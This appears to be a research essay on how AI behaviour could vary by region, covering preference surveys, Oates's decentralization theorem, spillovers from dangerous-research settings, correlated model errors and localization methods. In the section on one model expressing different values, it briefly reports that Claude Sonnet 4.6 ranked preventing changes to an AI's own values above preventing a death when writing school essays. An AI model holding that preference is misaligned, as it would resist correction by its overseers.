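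*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used larger and more representative samples. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in those countries' main languages. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a request for travel tips, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama, Meta's language model. The researchers prepared the other three, two of which took opposite sides on some value while the third was balanced.

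Most of the requests tested one of two differences that the World Values Survey has found between societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's score for each difference was the average of their choices on the requests that tested it.

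In every country, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores were secular and self-expressive.

This uniformity also makes preferences harder to measure. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and wants an answer that draws on her faith, but all four answers on offer are secular, researchers can't learn this preference from her choice. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four ordinary model answers included one reflecting traditional values only 15 per cent of the time and one reflecting survival values 30 per cent of the time. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent. They used that method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the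 same five countries.

A company that asks people to rate its model's usual answers could wrongly conclude that everyone agrees, because those answers give people no chance to disagree. Community Alignment probably offers the best method so far to start estimating what each region wants. But it covers only five countries, far too few for a global setting, and its survey uses everyday requests, which don't show how much help with risky research people would allow.

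### Consultations run by AI companies

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Participants ranked four possible answers to requests on sensitive subjects, and a model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

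The 80 per cent figure is encouraging for OpenAI, but it reflects more than agreement with the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Participants also judged each request separately, without considering wider effects, such as people using a permissive rule for mass persuasion.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these participants' reasons in *CoVal*. Participants had rated statements about what a good answer should do or avoid, and could add their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one statement was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context, so no answer could satisfy both.

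The researchers then tested whether the statements predicted choices between new answers, using 982 people and 140 of the requests. People chose the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, where guessing would get 50. The scores matched the group's average order about 75 per cent of the time. The statements predicted a group's choices fairly well but an individual's only slightly. The new answers were all versions of the same popular answer, which must have made them harder to tell apart.

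Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covered far more people, but less precisely. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries in 70 languages, asking what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand and which developments would go against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

Worries about surveillance and privacy came up in 17 per cent of interviews in Western Europe and 7 per cent in East Asia, where people worried more about losing the ability to think for themselves. The most common hope worldwide was to do better work, but that gives almost no guidance on how a model should behave. The interviews also left out everyone who dislikes Claude or cannot access it, and those people may be the majority in some countries.

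### Disagreement inside a region

All of this assumes that it makes sense to speak of what a region wants. When loss is squared distance, there is a simple way to check. If everyone gets the average of all people's ideal settings, the average loss per person is the variance of those ideals, and the variance has two parts:

total variance = variance between regional averages + average variance within regions

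Suppose residents of two equally large countries want, on average, settings of 4.5 and 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2 in each country. The variance between the countries is 0.25, and the variance within them is 4. Giving each country its own average setting would lower the loss from 4.25 to 4, or by only 6 per cent. In the three-region example, by contrast, the whole loss of about 6.9 comes from differences between regions, because each region has a single ideal.

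Real opinions seem to be closer to the two-country case. In Anthropic's interviews, the share of people who were not positive about AI ranged from 24 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa to 36 per cent in Western Europe. By a rough calculation from the twelve regions' figures, differences between regions account for less than 1 per cent of the variance. However, these figures measure attitudes to AI, not which setting people want, and a yes-or-no measure like this one always shows mostly disagreement within regions unless some regions are close to unanimous.

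Ratings of answers also vary within countries. Zhang and colleagues found a wide spread within all five countries. Kirk and colleagues looked for the single model that would please the most Americans, but Americans chose it only 45 per cent of the time, even when the alternatives were just three other models picked at random.

Regions could still differ more on particular subjects. Blasphemy is a likely case, since only some countries punish it. Anyone estimating each region's ideal for a setting should first work out how much of the disagreement about it is between regions rather than within them.

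### Governments and residents

A region's government and its residents may want different things. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 71 per cent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20 per cent trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. Independent experts were trusted by 43 per cent and AI companies by 15 per cent.

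Low trust doesn't prove that officials would choose a different setting from residents. Finding out would require asking officials and a random sample of residents the same questions, which none of the company consultations did. Until someone does, a government's position is weak evidence of what its residents want, though it may matter more in practice because the government can block the system.

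### Stated wishes and actual choices

People's general statements about AI poorly predict which answers they prefer. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important it was that a model be factual, creative, in line with their values and so on. Afterwards, they rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice of the best answer. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings, although they think the design of the task may be partly responsible.

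People's preferences are hard to tell apart partly because almost everyone wants the same obvious things. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness received average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Participants disagreed far more about whether a model should share their values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. They also described in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses those descriptions and warns that they reflect "top of mind" preferences, shaped by recent news.

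Specific questions seem to work better than general ones, since the statements Hitzig and colleagues collected for each request predicted choices to some extent. An estimate of a region's ideal setting for risky research would therefore be more credible if it came from judgments on many concrete requests than from a question like "How cautious should AI be?"

### People who get used to the default

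People may also come to want whatever their current AI system does. One Japanese student told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude seemed to be drawing the line between the two of them, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". If many users feel this way, a survey taken once a system is widely used will partly measure the system's influence.

The American survey is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't use AI. The heaviest users were also less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Using AI may have changed their minds, but people who were already relaxed about AI may also have used it more. Anthropic notes that nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with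 30 per cent of the public, so the second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

Researchers could separate the two by questioning the same people before they start using a system and again months later. If their answers gradually shifted towards the system's usual answers, while those of similar people who had not used it did not, that would be good evidence of adaptation.

### Scales that differ between cultures

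A score of 70 on PRISM's slider may be high praise from one person and mild approval from another. If people in one country tend to use the ends of the scale and people in another stay near the middle, averaging the scores gives the first country more influence. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

They collected scores anyway, because a researcher can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. If two countries have different average scores but rank the answers in the same order, they may differ only in how people use the scale. Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, though, and the weighted total in the three-region example needs that information.

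The survey method can also affect people's answers. The World Values Survey used web and postal forms in Japan and web forms and telephone calls in the United States, instead of its usual face-to-face interviews. People may admit to an unpopular view more readily on a form than to a stranger, so part of the difference between answers in Japan and Nigeria, for example, could come from the method.

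### Does everyone want today's default?

The early climate studies assumed that every region wants its past climate back. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that everyone wants to keep the answers systems give today. A company makes this assumption in practice if it treats its system's current behaviour as neutral and asks only whether a proposed change would upset anyone.

Zhang and colleagues compared people's values with those in 21 models' English answers. They counted a person as matched if she was at least as secular as the least secular model and at least as self-expressive as the least self-expressive one. Even by this generous standard, the models matched only 41 per cent of people. The rest were more traditional or more focused on security than any of the models.

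This result probably overstates the dissatisfaction. The main analysis left out every case in which a participant picked Llama's default answer, and those cases are some of the best evidence that people were content. Some participants may also have liked an answer for its style rather than its values. Still, the result makes it unlikely that everyone wants the default.

The default also varies by language. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them gave more traditional and security-minded answers. Someone who wanted to preserve today's behaviour would have to choose between giving everyone the English answers and keeping each language's own.

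OpenAI's 80 per cent agreement is compatible with the other result, though it seems to point the other way. Agreement was especially high on principles such as expressing uncertainty and staying objective, which few people anywhere would oppose. The default may be close to what most people want for that kind of behaviour, but that assumption looks much less plausible for politics, sex and religion.

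In Anthropic's interviews, 11.7 per cent of people worried that AI is too restricted, and 10.8 per cent that it is too permissive or agreeable. Where the two groups mean the same behaviour, their wishes nearly cancel out in the average, like the northern and tropical wishes in Pfrommer's study. Some of these people may not disagree, though, since one person can want a model to refuse less and flatter less.

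In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies worked with Stanford University to consult 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants read briefing materials that outside academics and non-profit groups had checked for balance, questioned experts and talked in small groups before giving their views. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardized ones. But they wanted agents to ask users about their preferences, not infer them from location or language. A setting based on a regional average would infer preferences from location, so it would go against what participants wanted unless users could change it.

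## Deciding which settings have to be shared

Regions need to compromise only on settings that must be the same everywhere. A company could let its system answer a question about arranged marriage differently in Nigeria and Japan, and few people outside those countries would notice. But the setting for help with virus research has to be shared, because a virus can spread across borders.

Whether regions should share a setting usually depends on three things: whether one region's value affects people elsewhere, whether the system can technically behave differently by place, and how much each extra version costs. If the system can't vary by place, regions have to share the setting. If it can, a regional version makes sense when it lowers the loss by more than it costs and its spillovers (effects on people in other regions) are weak. Strong spillovers usually call for a common floor, meaning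 limits on behaviour that no regional version may change. Regions can still differ in whatever the floor leaves open.

### Oates's decentralization theorem

Economists developed this reasoning for public services such as parks and schools, which either a national government or local ones can provide. In 1972, Wallace Oates gave the standard answer to which should provide them, known as the decentralization theorem. *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, by Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, quotes the theorem, which assumes that central provision saves no money and that one area's provision doesn't affect other areas. Under those conditions, welfare is at least as high, and usually higher, if each area gets its own efficient level of a service than if all areas get any single level.

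The proof is short when loss is squared distance. Without spillovers, each region's loss depends only on its own setting, so choosing settings separately minimizes every region's loss. A single shared value can't give any region a lower loss, because each region could have chosen that value for itself.

The theorem also assumes that a central government provides the same level everywhere, as Koethenbuerger (2007) points out in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, argued that it usually would, because it doesn't know what people in each place want and because voters press for equal treatment. An AI company certainly has the first problem. But a company in California can still choose ten values for ten regions, so who chooses a setting and whether it varies are separate questions.

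The theorem fails when there are spillovers, because a region that chooses for itself ignores the effects on its neighbours. Besley and Coate (2003) studied two communities with different tastes. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, summarize the result as showing that separate provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong. In a similar model, where each region benefits from its own spending and a fraction of its neighbour's, Koethenbuerger found that slightly larger spillovers can make separate provision even more attractive, because the region that spends heavily also helps the other one. Even so, the advantage switches from separate to central provision at most once as spillovers grow.

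The theorem also fails when there are fixed costs, for the simpler reason that one investment can serve everybody. Large AI models are an extreme case. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) notes that these models need such immense resources that developers must reuse them many times to justify the expense.

### How many versions the three regions need

In the three-region example, the best shared setting is the average of the ideals weighted by population:

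0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.20 × 9 = 4.45

With one shared setting of 4.45, the total loss is 6.95. With two versions, the best arrangement sets A and B to 3.31 and C to its ideal of 9, which cuts the loss to 1.77. Grouping B with C would give a loss of 2.04, and grouping A with C would give 6.78. With three versions, every region gets its ideal and the loss is zero.

The second version therefore reduces the total loss by 5.18, and the third reduces it by only another 1.77. If the company could express the cost of a version in the same units, and that cost were 3, it should build two versions. This method gives small regions little weight. A country with 1 per cent of the people, as far from the shared setting as C is, adds only about 0.2 to the total loss, so it would rarely justify its own version however unhappy its people were.

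Spillovers change the result, and their form matters as much as their strength. If each region's effective setting is half its own setting and half the population average, Region A, with its own version at 2, would have an effective setting of (2 + 4.45) / 2 = 3.225. But if a single misuse anywhere could start an epidemic, the most permissive version might set the risk for everyone.

| Versions | No spillovers | Half own setting, half average | Most permissive version decides |
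|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 4.45 | 6.95 | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| Two, at 3.31 (A and B) and 9 (C) | 1.77 | 3.07 | 27.65 |
| Three, at each region's ideal | 0 | 1.74 | 27.65 |

In the middle column, three versions are still much better than one, although each extra version saves only three-quarters as much as it would without spillovers. Regions also gain from exaggerating their preferences. Region A wants a setting of 2 but experiences an effective setting of 3.225, so it would like a version stricter than its ideal. If every region adjusts its own version this way, A's ends up at 0, B's at about 5.9 and C's at 10. The loss falls to 0.77 because A's and C's exaggerations largely cancel out.

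In the last column, separate versions are far worse than a compromise. Region C gets exactly what it wants, but A and B face a risk level of 9 whatever they do. A and B may be worse off than the table suggests, because the system still refuses to help their own laboratories, so they bear the risk without the benefits.

Real spillovers probably fall in between. If a share *s* of the effect on each region comes from the most permissive version and the rest from its own, having three versions leaves a loss of 27.65*s*². This equals the compromise's loss of 6.95 when *s* is almost exactly one half. Regions do better with their own versions when *s* is lower than that and with a shared one when it is higher, the same pattern Besley and Coate found.

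### Four settings

Regional differences are easiest to justify for tone and family advice. If an assistant in one country advises a daughter to consult her parents and an assistant in another advises her to decide for herself, the effects stay mostly within each family, though they may not if relatives live in different countries. Tone is easy to vary, but advice that reflects a country's values is harder to produce. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that AI should use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms. Participants in Stanford's forum would go further and let each user decide, which also suits people who disagree with their neighbours.

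Contested historical claims are harder. Suppose two countries disagree over whether a wartime killing was a massacre. A company could easily give each country the account its government prefers, but its answers would end up in schoolbooks and news articles that people read elsewhere, and descendants of the victims may live on both sides of the border. The dispute is also partly factual. If the records show that 3,000 people died, averaging the two governments' preferred numbers would be a bad compromise. It seems reasonable to use the same standards of evidence everywhere and let regional versions differ in which events they cover at length and which local names they use.

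OpenAI's rules come close to setting a common floor for all regions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI will never use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in products such as ChatGPT. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), localization may not override any principle above the "guideline" level, the label for defaults that are easiest to change. However, the rule makes an exception for legal compliance, and disputes over history and blasphemy are the kind that governments pass laws about. OpenAI promises to be transparent when it adapts a model significantly because of local law, so users might at least learn that they are getting a different answer.

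Regions need to share minimum restrictions on help with dangerous research, at least for requests that could lead to an epidemic. A company can vary its answers by region, but a user in region A can get region C's version by connecting through a server there. Shared restrictions would not bind people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The restrictions need not cover all risky research, and treating it as one setting would hide differences between kinds of research. A system that finds security flaws, for example, may help defenders repair software used worldwide, so a permissive region could benefit its neighbours.

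Regions might also compete to be permissive in order to attract laboratories, which economists call a race to the bottom. The United States gave its states some responsibility for environmental protection in the 1980s, and Oates reports that the handful of studies on this period all found no such race. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary regulation, but much less so about pathogens, where one permissive region would be enough to do the damage.

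Agents that act across borders create spillovers almost by definition. Suppose a user in region A asks an agent to buy a used car from someone in region C, where buyers routinely bluff about their best offer. The agent could follow A's norms or C's, and it may not know where the seller lives. Writing a separate rule for every pair of regions soon becomes a lot of work, because three regions have three pairs but a hundred countries have 4,950. A shared rule for cross-border dealings, such as a ban on lying about the goods or about who is paying, would avoid most of this work. When everyone involved is in the same region, the agent can follow that region's rule.

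Oates's rule of thumb is that the lowest level of government whose territory contains both the benefits and the costs of a service should provide it. This rule fits all four cases fairly well. For family advice, the lowest such level may be a single household, and for pathogens it is the whole world.

### How far the comparison with climate goes

Solar geoengineering most resembles the last column of the table, since a country can't protect itself from its neighbour's cooling by choosing not to do any itself. Among AI settings, help with dangerous research is the most similar.

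The comparison is weak for most other settings, because their uniformity has a different cause. Koethenbuerger excluded goods that reach both regions equally, since they are uniform by nature and no government could vary them. Cooling is close to being such a good, but a chatbot's tone isn't. If two countries get the same tone, this is usually because a company finds one version cheaper to build and maintain. A region can reasonably ask the company to spend more on a separate version.

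AI also has many settings, while countries bargaining over geoengineering would argue mainly about one overall level of cooling and, to a limited extent, where to apply it. With many settings, a region that cares strongly about religion and another that cares strongly about biological research could each give way on the other's subject. This makes agreement easier, but somebody has to repeat the sorting test for each setting.

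An AI setting is also usually easier to reverse, since a company can withdraw a new system prompt within hours, whereas reflective particles linger in the atmosphere. Regions can therefore try a setting before they agree to keep it. Dangerous research is again the exception, because a company can't take back instructions that someone has already copied.

The last difference is that AI has several suppliers. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people could move to the town whose services they preferred, and AI users can choose the supplier they prefer without moving. In practice, people have sorted themselves less neatly than Tiebout expected. American communities became more alike over time, according to a study by Rhode and Strumpf (2003) that Agrawal and colleagues cite. Choosing between suppliers also helps only if their systems really differ.

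### When many decision-makers use one model

Sharing one model has another possible drawback, even for regions that want the same things, because its mistakes happen everywhere at once. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's entire crop if every farmer plants the same variety.

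*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm without any such shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first firm. If the second firm ranks the candidates itself, it brings new information.

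The theorem assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that a firm does better when its competitor ranks less accurately. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own judgement is, there is some more accurate algorithm that both would rationally adopt even though their hires would be worse overall. This isn't true of every more accurate algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would find the two best candidates. The theorem also depends on firms competing for the same people, so it applies poorly to regions that use a model for separate purposes, such as advising their own patients.

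Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make systems fail the same people. They compared the proportion of people whom every system failed with the proportion expected if the systems failed independently. Systems trained on identical data generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on separate samples. Sharing a large pre-trained model gave mixed results. In the image tests, systems built on a shared model had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch.

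Evidence from language models suggests that buying from different suppliers gives less protection than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement may come from unusually tempting wrong answers, which would also mislead people.

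Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Yet the firms made their best hires when they all used the latest models. The errors of these models were more alike than those of randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this drawback.

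A newer test makes the same point about copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten agents were therefore worth about 1.4.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures are less alarming than they look, because the study measured error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, and a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. If two people answered 50 per cent to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 without any shared bias. A comparison with human forecasters'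 errors would be more informative. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing models' behaviour directly, since a different company or architecture is weak evidence that their errors are independent.

Researchers dispute how much this matters. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm leaves more people jobless. If the number of jobs is fixed, the algorithm can change who gets a job but not how many people do. They take the loss of information more seriously, because varied algorithms can correct one another's mistakes and explore options that a single algorithm would miss. A company could recover some of this by combining several algorithms into one, although Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is practical. *Price of Anarchy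 of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

The risk that all regions get the same errors is at most a modest argument for separate versions, and only for versions that differ deeply. If three regions use the same model with different prompts, each may get family advice that suits its tastes, but all three may still get the same wrong dose of a medicine. A stronger argument may be that regions with different settings can learn from one another's results.

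### One model can express different values

Using one model everywhere doesn't guarantee that a setting will have the same value everywhere. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The models chose between two options at a time, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or in answer to the bare question with no task.

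In one test, researchers had five AI models choose which of two countries had, for example, a more interesting culture or cooler people. All five favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script than when answering the question on its own. The researchers also tested rewording on one model. Changing the task significantly altered that model's choices in 37 per cent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10 per cent.

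In the other test, models ranked 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving a million dollars. The broad order hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the trade-offs did. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other varied across tasks, with the highest of five estimates 2.47 times the lowest. Noise in the estimates exaggerates this range somewhat. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death when it was writing school essays, but it did so for none of them when asked the question on its own.

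Trhlik and colleagues used only English and forced the models to pick one of two options, so the results may not carry over to ordinary conversations. If they do, two regions could share a model and still get answers that reflect different values, because one uses it mostly for homework and the other mostly for videos. A company would then have to test a common floor on dangerous research in homework, fiction, programming and other everyday tasks, and in each region's languages.

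## Building regional versions of one system

A company that wants its family advice to differ between Nigeria and Japan can start by naming the country in the system prompt. If that isn't enough, it can have the model imitate a panel of local people, train it further on answers that local people prefer, or offer a separate model built for the country. Each method costs more than the one before, but spending more doesn't always bring the answers closer to what people in the country want.

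### Naming the country

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested the cheapest method, which is to change the prompt. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Colombia. In some runs they only translated the question. In others they also told the model "I am from Egypt", asked it to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked how someone from Egypt would answer.

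The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of real survey respondents, compared with its plain English answers. Distance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the model moved further away.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
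| "I am from ..." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from ... | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| How would someone from ... answer? | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Translation alone moved three of the four models slightly further from local opinion. Telling the models where the user comes from, which a company can often guess, helped only a little. Most models did best when asked to predict local opinion. GPT-5.4's distance from local opinion fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. It could hardly have fallen to zero, because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree.

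A regional version of a model needs to do more than predict local opinion accurately. A model may correctly predict how Egyptians rate the importance of God and still give advice that few Egyptians would like. A company could have the model predict local opinion first and then use that prediction when writing its advice, but Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test this.

The prompts worked best for countries that differ strongly from the English-speaking ones, including Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on questions about religion. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained no more than 0.025 even when predicting, and Qwen got worse. GPT-5.4 also predicted much more trust in institutions than respondents in India had expressed, and it missed the unusually high trust in China. The models seem to capture large cultural differences roughly but few of the small ones.

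### A panel of simulated local people

Dao-Sy and colleagues found that a paragraph about a country's values barely changed a model's answers, but that describing several imaginary people worked better. For each country, they wrote four prompts in the local language, based on the World Values Survey. Three described a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and the fourth described the country as a whole. Under each prompt, the model chose between options A and B in a crash dilemma, and a program recorded how strongly it leaned towards B. The researchers used the average of the four leanings as the starting point for the country's answer, without changing the model itself.

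The researchers wanted disagreement within the panel to limit how far the model moves. Suppose each persona's leaning equals the country's true leaning plus a random error with variance τ², and the model's default is Δ away from the true leaning. With *N* personas, the best fraction of the suggested correction to apply is

γ\* = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

If Δ is 1 and four personas have a variance of 1, the model should make 80 per cent of the correction, or half of it if the variance is 4. Nobody knows Δ in advance, so the program can't use this formula directly. Instead, it searches twice near the panel's average for an answer that no persona strongly dislikes, and keeps less of the result when the two searches disagree. It also pulls each decision towards the average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

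The test covered 20 countries with 310 dilemmas each. Dao-Sy and colleagues summarized a model's choices in six numbers, such as how often it spared the young or the larger group, and measured the distance from the same six numbers for people in that country. These are the average distances for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training):

| Method | Distance from people's choices |
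|---|---|
| Default model | 0.454 |
| Paragraph describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Fixed correction for each country | 0.439 |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 0.430 |
| One prompt asking it to answer as six people | 0.364 |
| Full panel method | 0.346 |

Across seven models, the full method reduced the distance by 10 to 24 per cent in six of them and by 3 per cent in the smallest. The distance for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 0.849 to 0.668, but its ordering of the six concerns still had almost no correlation with people's.

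A good part of the improvement probably comes from making decisions less extreme rather than from knowing the country. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method reduced the distance by at least 0.067. Using the profile of a random country, or of the most different one, shrank that reduction by no more than 0.003. The loss was larger on a 14-billion-parameter model, about 0.02. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favors less extreme decisions, which averaging several personas tends to produce for any country.

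The search for an answer that no persona dislikes didn't help either. Removing it slightly improved the average result on all seven models. The useful parts were the panel's average and the pull towards earlier decisions, which are much simpler to build.

The panel helped when a request didn't name the country. In one test, a model wrote five drafts of each short passage and the panel chose among them. The chosen passages mentioned 47 things typical of the target country, compared with 8 without the panel, although simply averaging the personas did as well, with 49. When the request already named the country, the panel lowered the count.

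### Local training and national models

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as local people's choices between possible answers. The Community Alignment dataset could supply these choices for five countries. For other countries, the company would have to collect its own. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that the countries that differ most from a model's default usually have the least data and computing power to correct that default.

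Storing the regional versions costs little by comparison, because a company can train a small add-on for each region and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites a system that runs thousands of such add-ons on one graphics processor. The main costs of an extra version are therefore local data and testing, and those are the costs to count when working out how many versions are worth building. Gârbacea also argues that training can change how a model reasons, while a prompt mostly changes surface features of its answers. Dao-Sy and colleagues compared only methods that need no training, so their figures can't show how much more fine-tuning would achieve.

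A country can also use a model built for its own language. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian, and Airavata, which was tuned on Hindi instructions. When asked to predict local answers, Airavata moved 0.031 closer to Indian respondents, about the same as Claude (0.032) but far less than Gemini (0.108). Jais moved 0.022 further from Arabic-speaking respondents, while all four international models moved closer. YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when asked to answer as a Russian (0.020 against 0.012), but clearly worse when asked to predict.

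This comparison is somewhat unfair to the national models. The versions of Jais and YandexGPT tested have 8 billion parameters, while Qwen has 235 billion. The score also measures improvement over a model's own English answer, so a national model that already gave local answers in English would have little room to improve. The results still suggest that a locally built model doesn't necessarily have local knowledge, but they don't show which models' answers local people would prefer.

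### What companies let a region change

AI companies generally apply their own rules in the same way across jurisdictions, with little allowance for local law or custom, according to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*. OpenAI has started to allow some regional differences. Its OpenAI for Countries programme aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions in its first phase. In Estonia, it is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. This is a fairly easy case because hardly anyone abroad objects to how Estonia orders its curriculum.

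OpenAI bases its rules for regional versions on the levels of authority in its Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, nobody can override "root" rules through a prompt, and only OpenAI can change "system" rules, for instance for younger users. Instructions from developers and users rank below those, followed by guidelines, which a model may set aside based on context. OpenAI also lists red lines for every deployment, regional versions included. Its models must not help with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, and nobody may use them to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life.

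The limits on local versions of ChatGPT are stricter. OpenAI said in February 2026 that a local version may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces the company to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also mark anything added.

These extra limits don't bind businesses and governments that build their own chatbots on OpenAI's models. OpenAI encourages them to follow the same principles but doesn't require it, though its usage policies still apply. A ministry's chatbot could therefore leave out awkward facts without telling users, and this might not break any red line.

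OpenAI published a new edition of the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) says that models need to understand people's values to act sensibly where their instructions are silent. Under the new edition, models should follow relevant social norms by default, and it describes how they should use memories and earlier conversations to work out what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow the user's taste, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). These changes favour adapting to individuals more than to countries. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to an earlier one in philosophy and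 practice, so the limits on localization have probably survived. But the Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its current models don't fully live up to it.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 also contains hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). During training, Claude uses the constitution to criticize and revise its answers. A limit learned this way is harder to remove for one region than a sentence in a prompt. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust many of its other defaults, so a country's preferences would more likely be included in those businesses' instructions than in a separate constitution.

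*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern as nested layers, in which universal values limit national and industry values, which in turn limit those of a single organization. This settles which rule takes priority, but someone still has to write the universal layer. *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) warns that a constitution written by one group may carry that group's culture into the model. The universal layer carries the same risk, which is a good reason to keep it short.

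### Personal versions

If people disagree mostly with others in their own country, national versions address only the smaller part of the disagreement. In the earlier two-country example, giving each country its own average still left a loss of 4 per person. A system that estimated each user's ideal setting would do better as long as its typical error was below 2 points.

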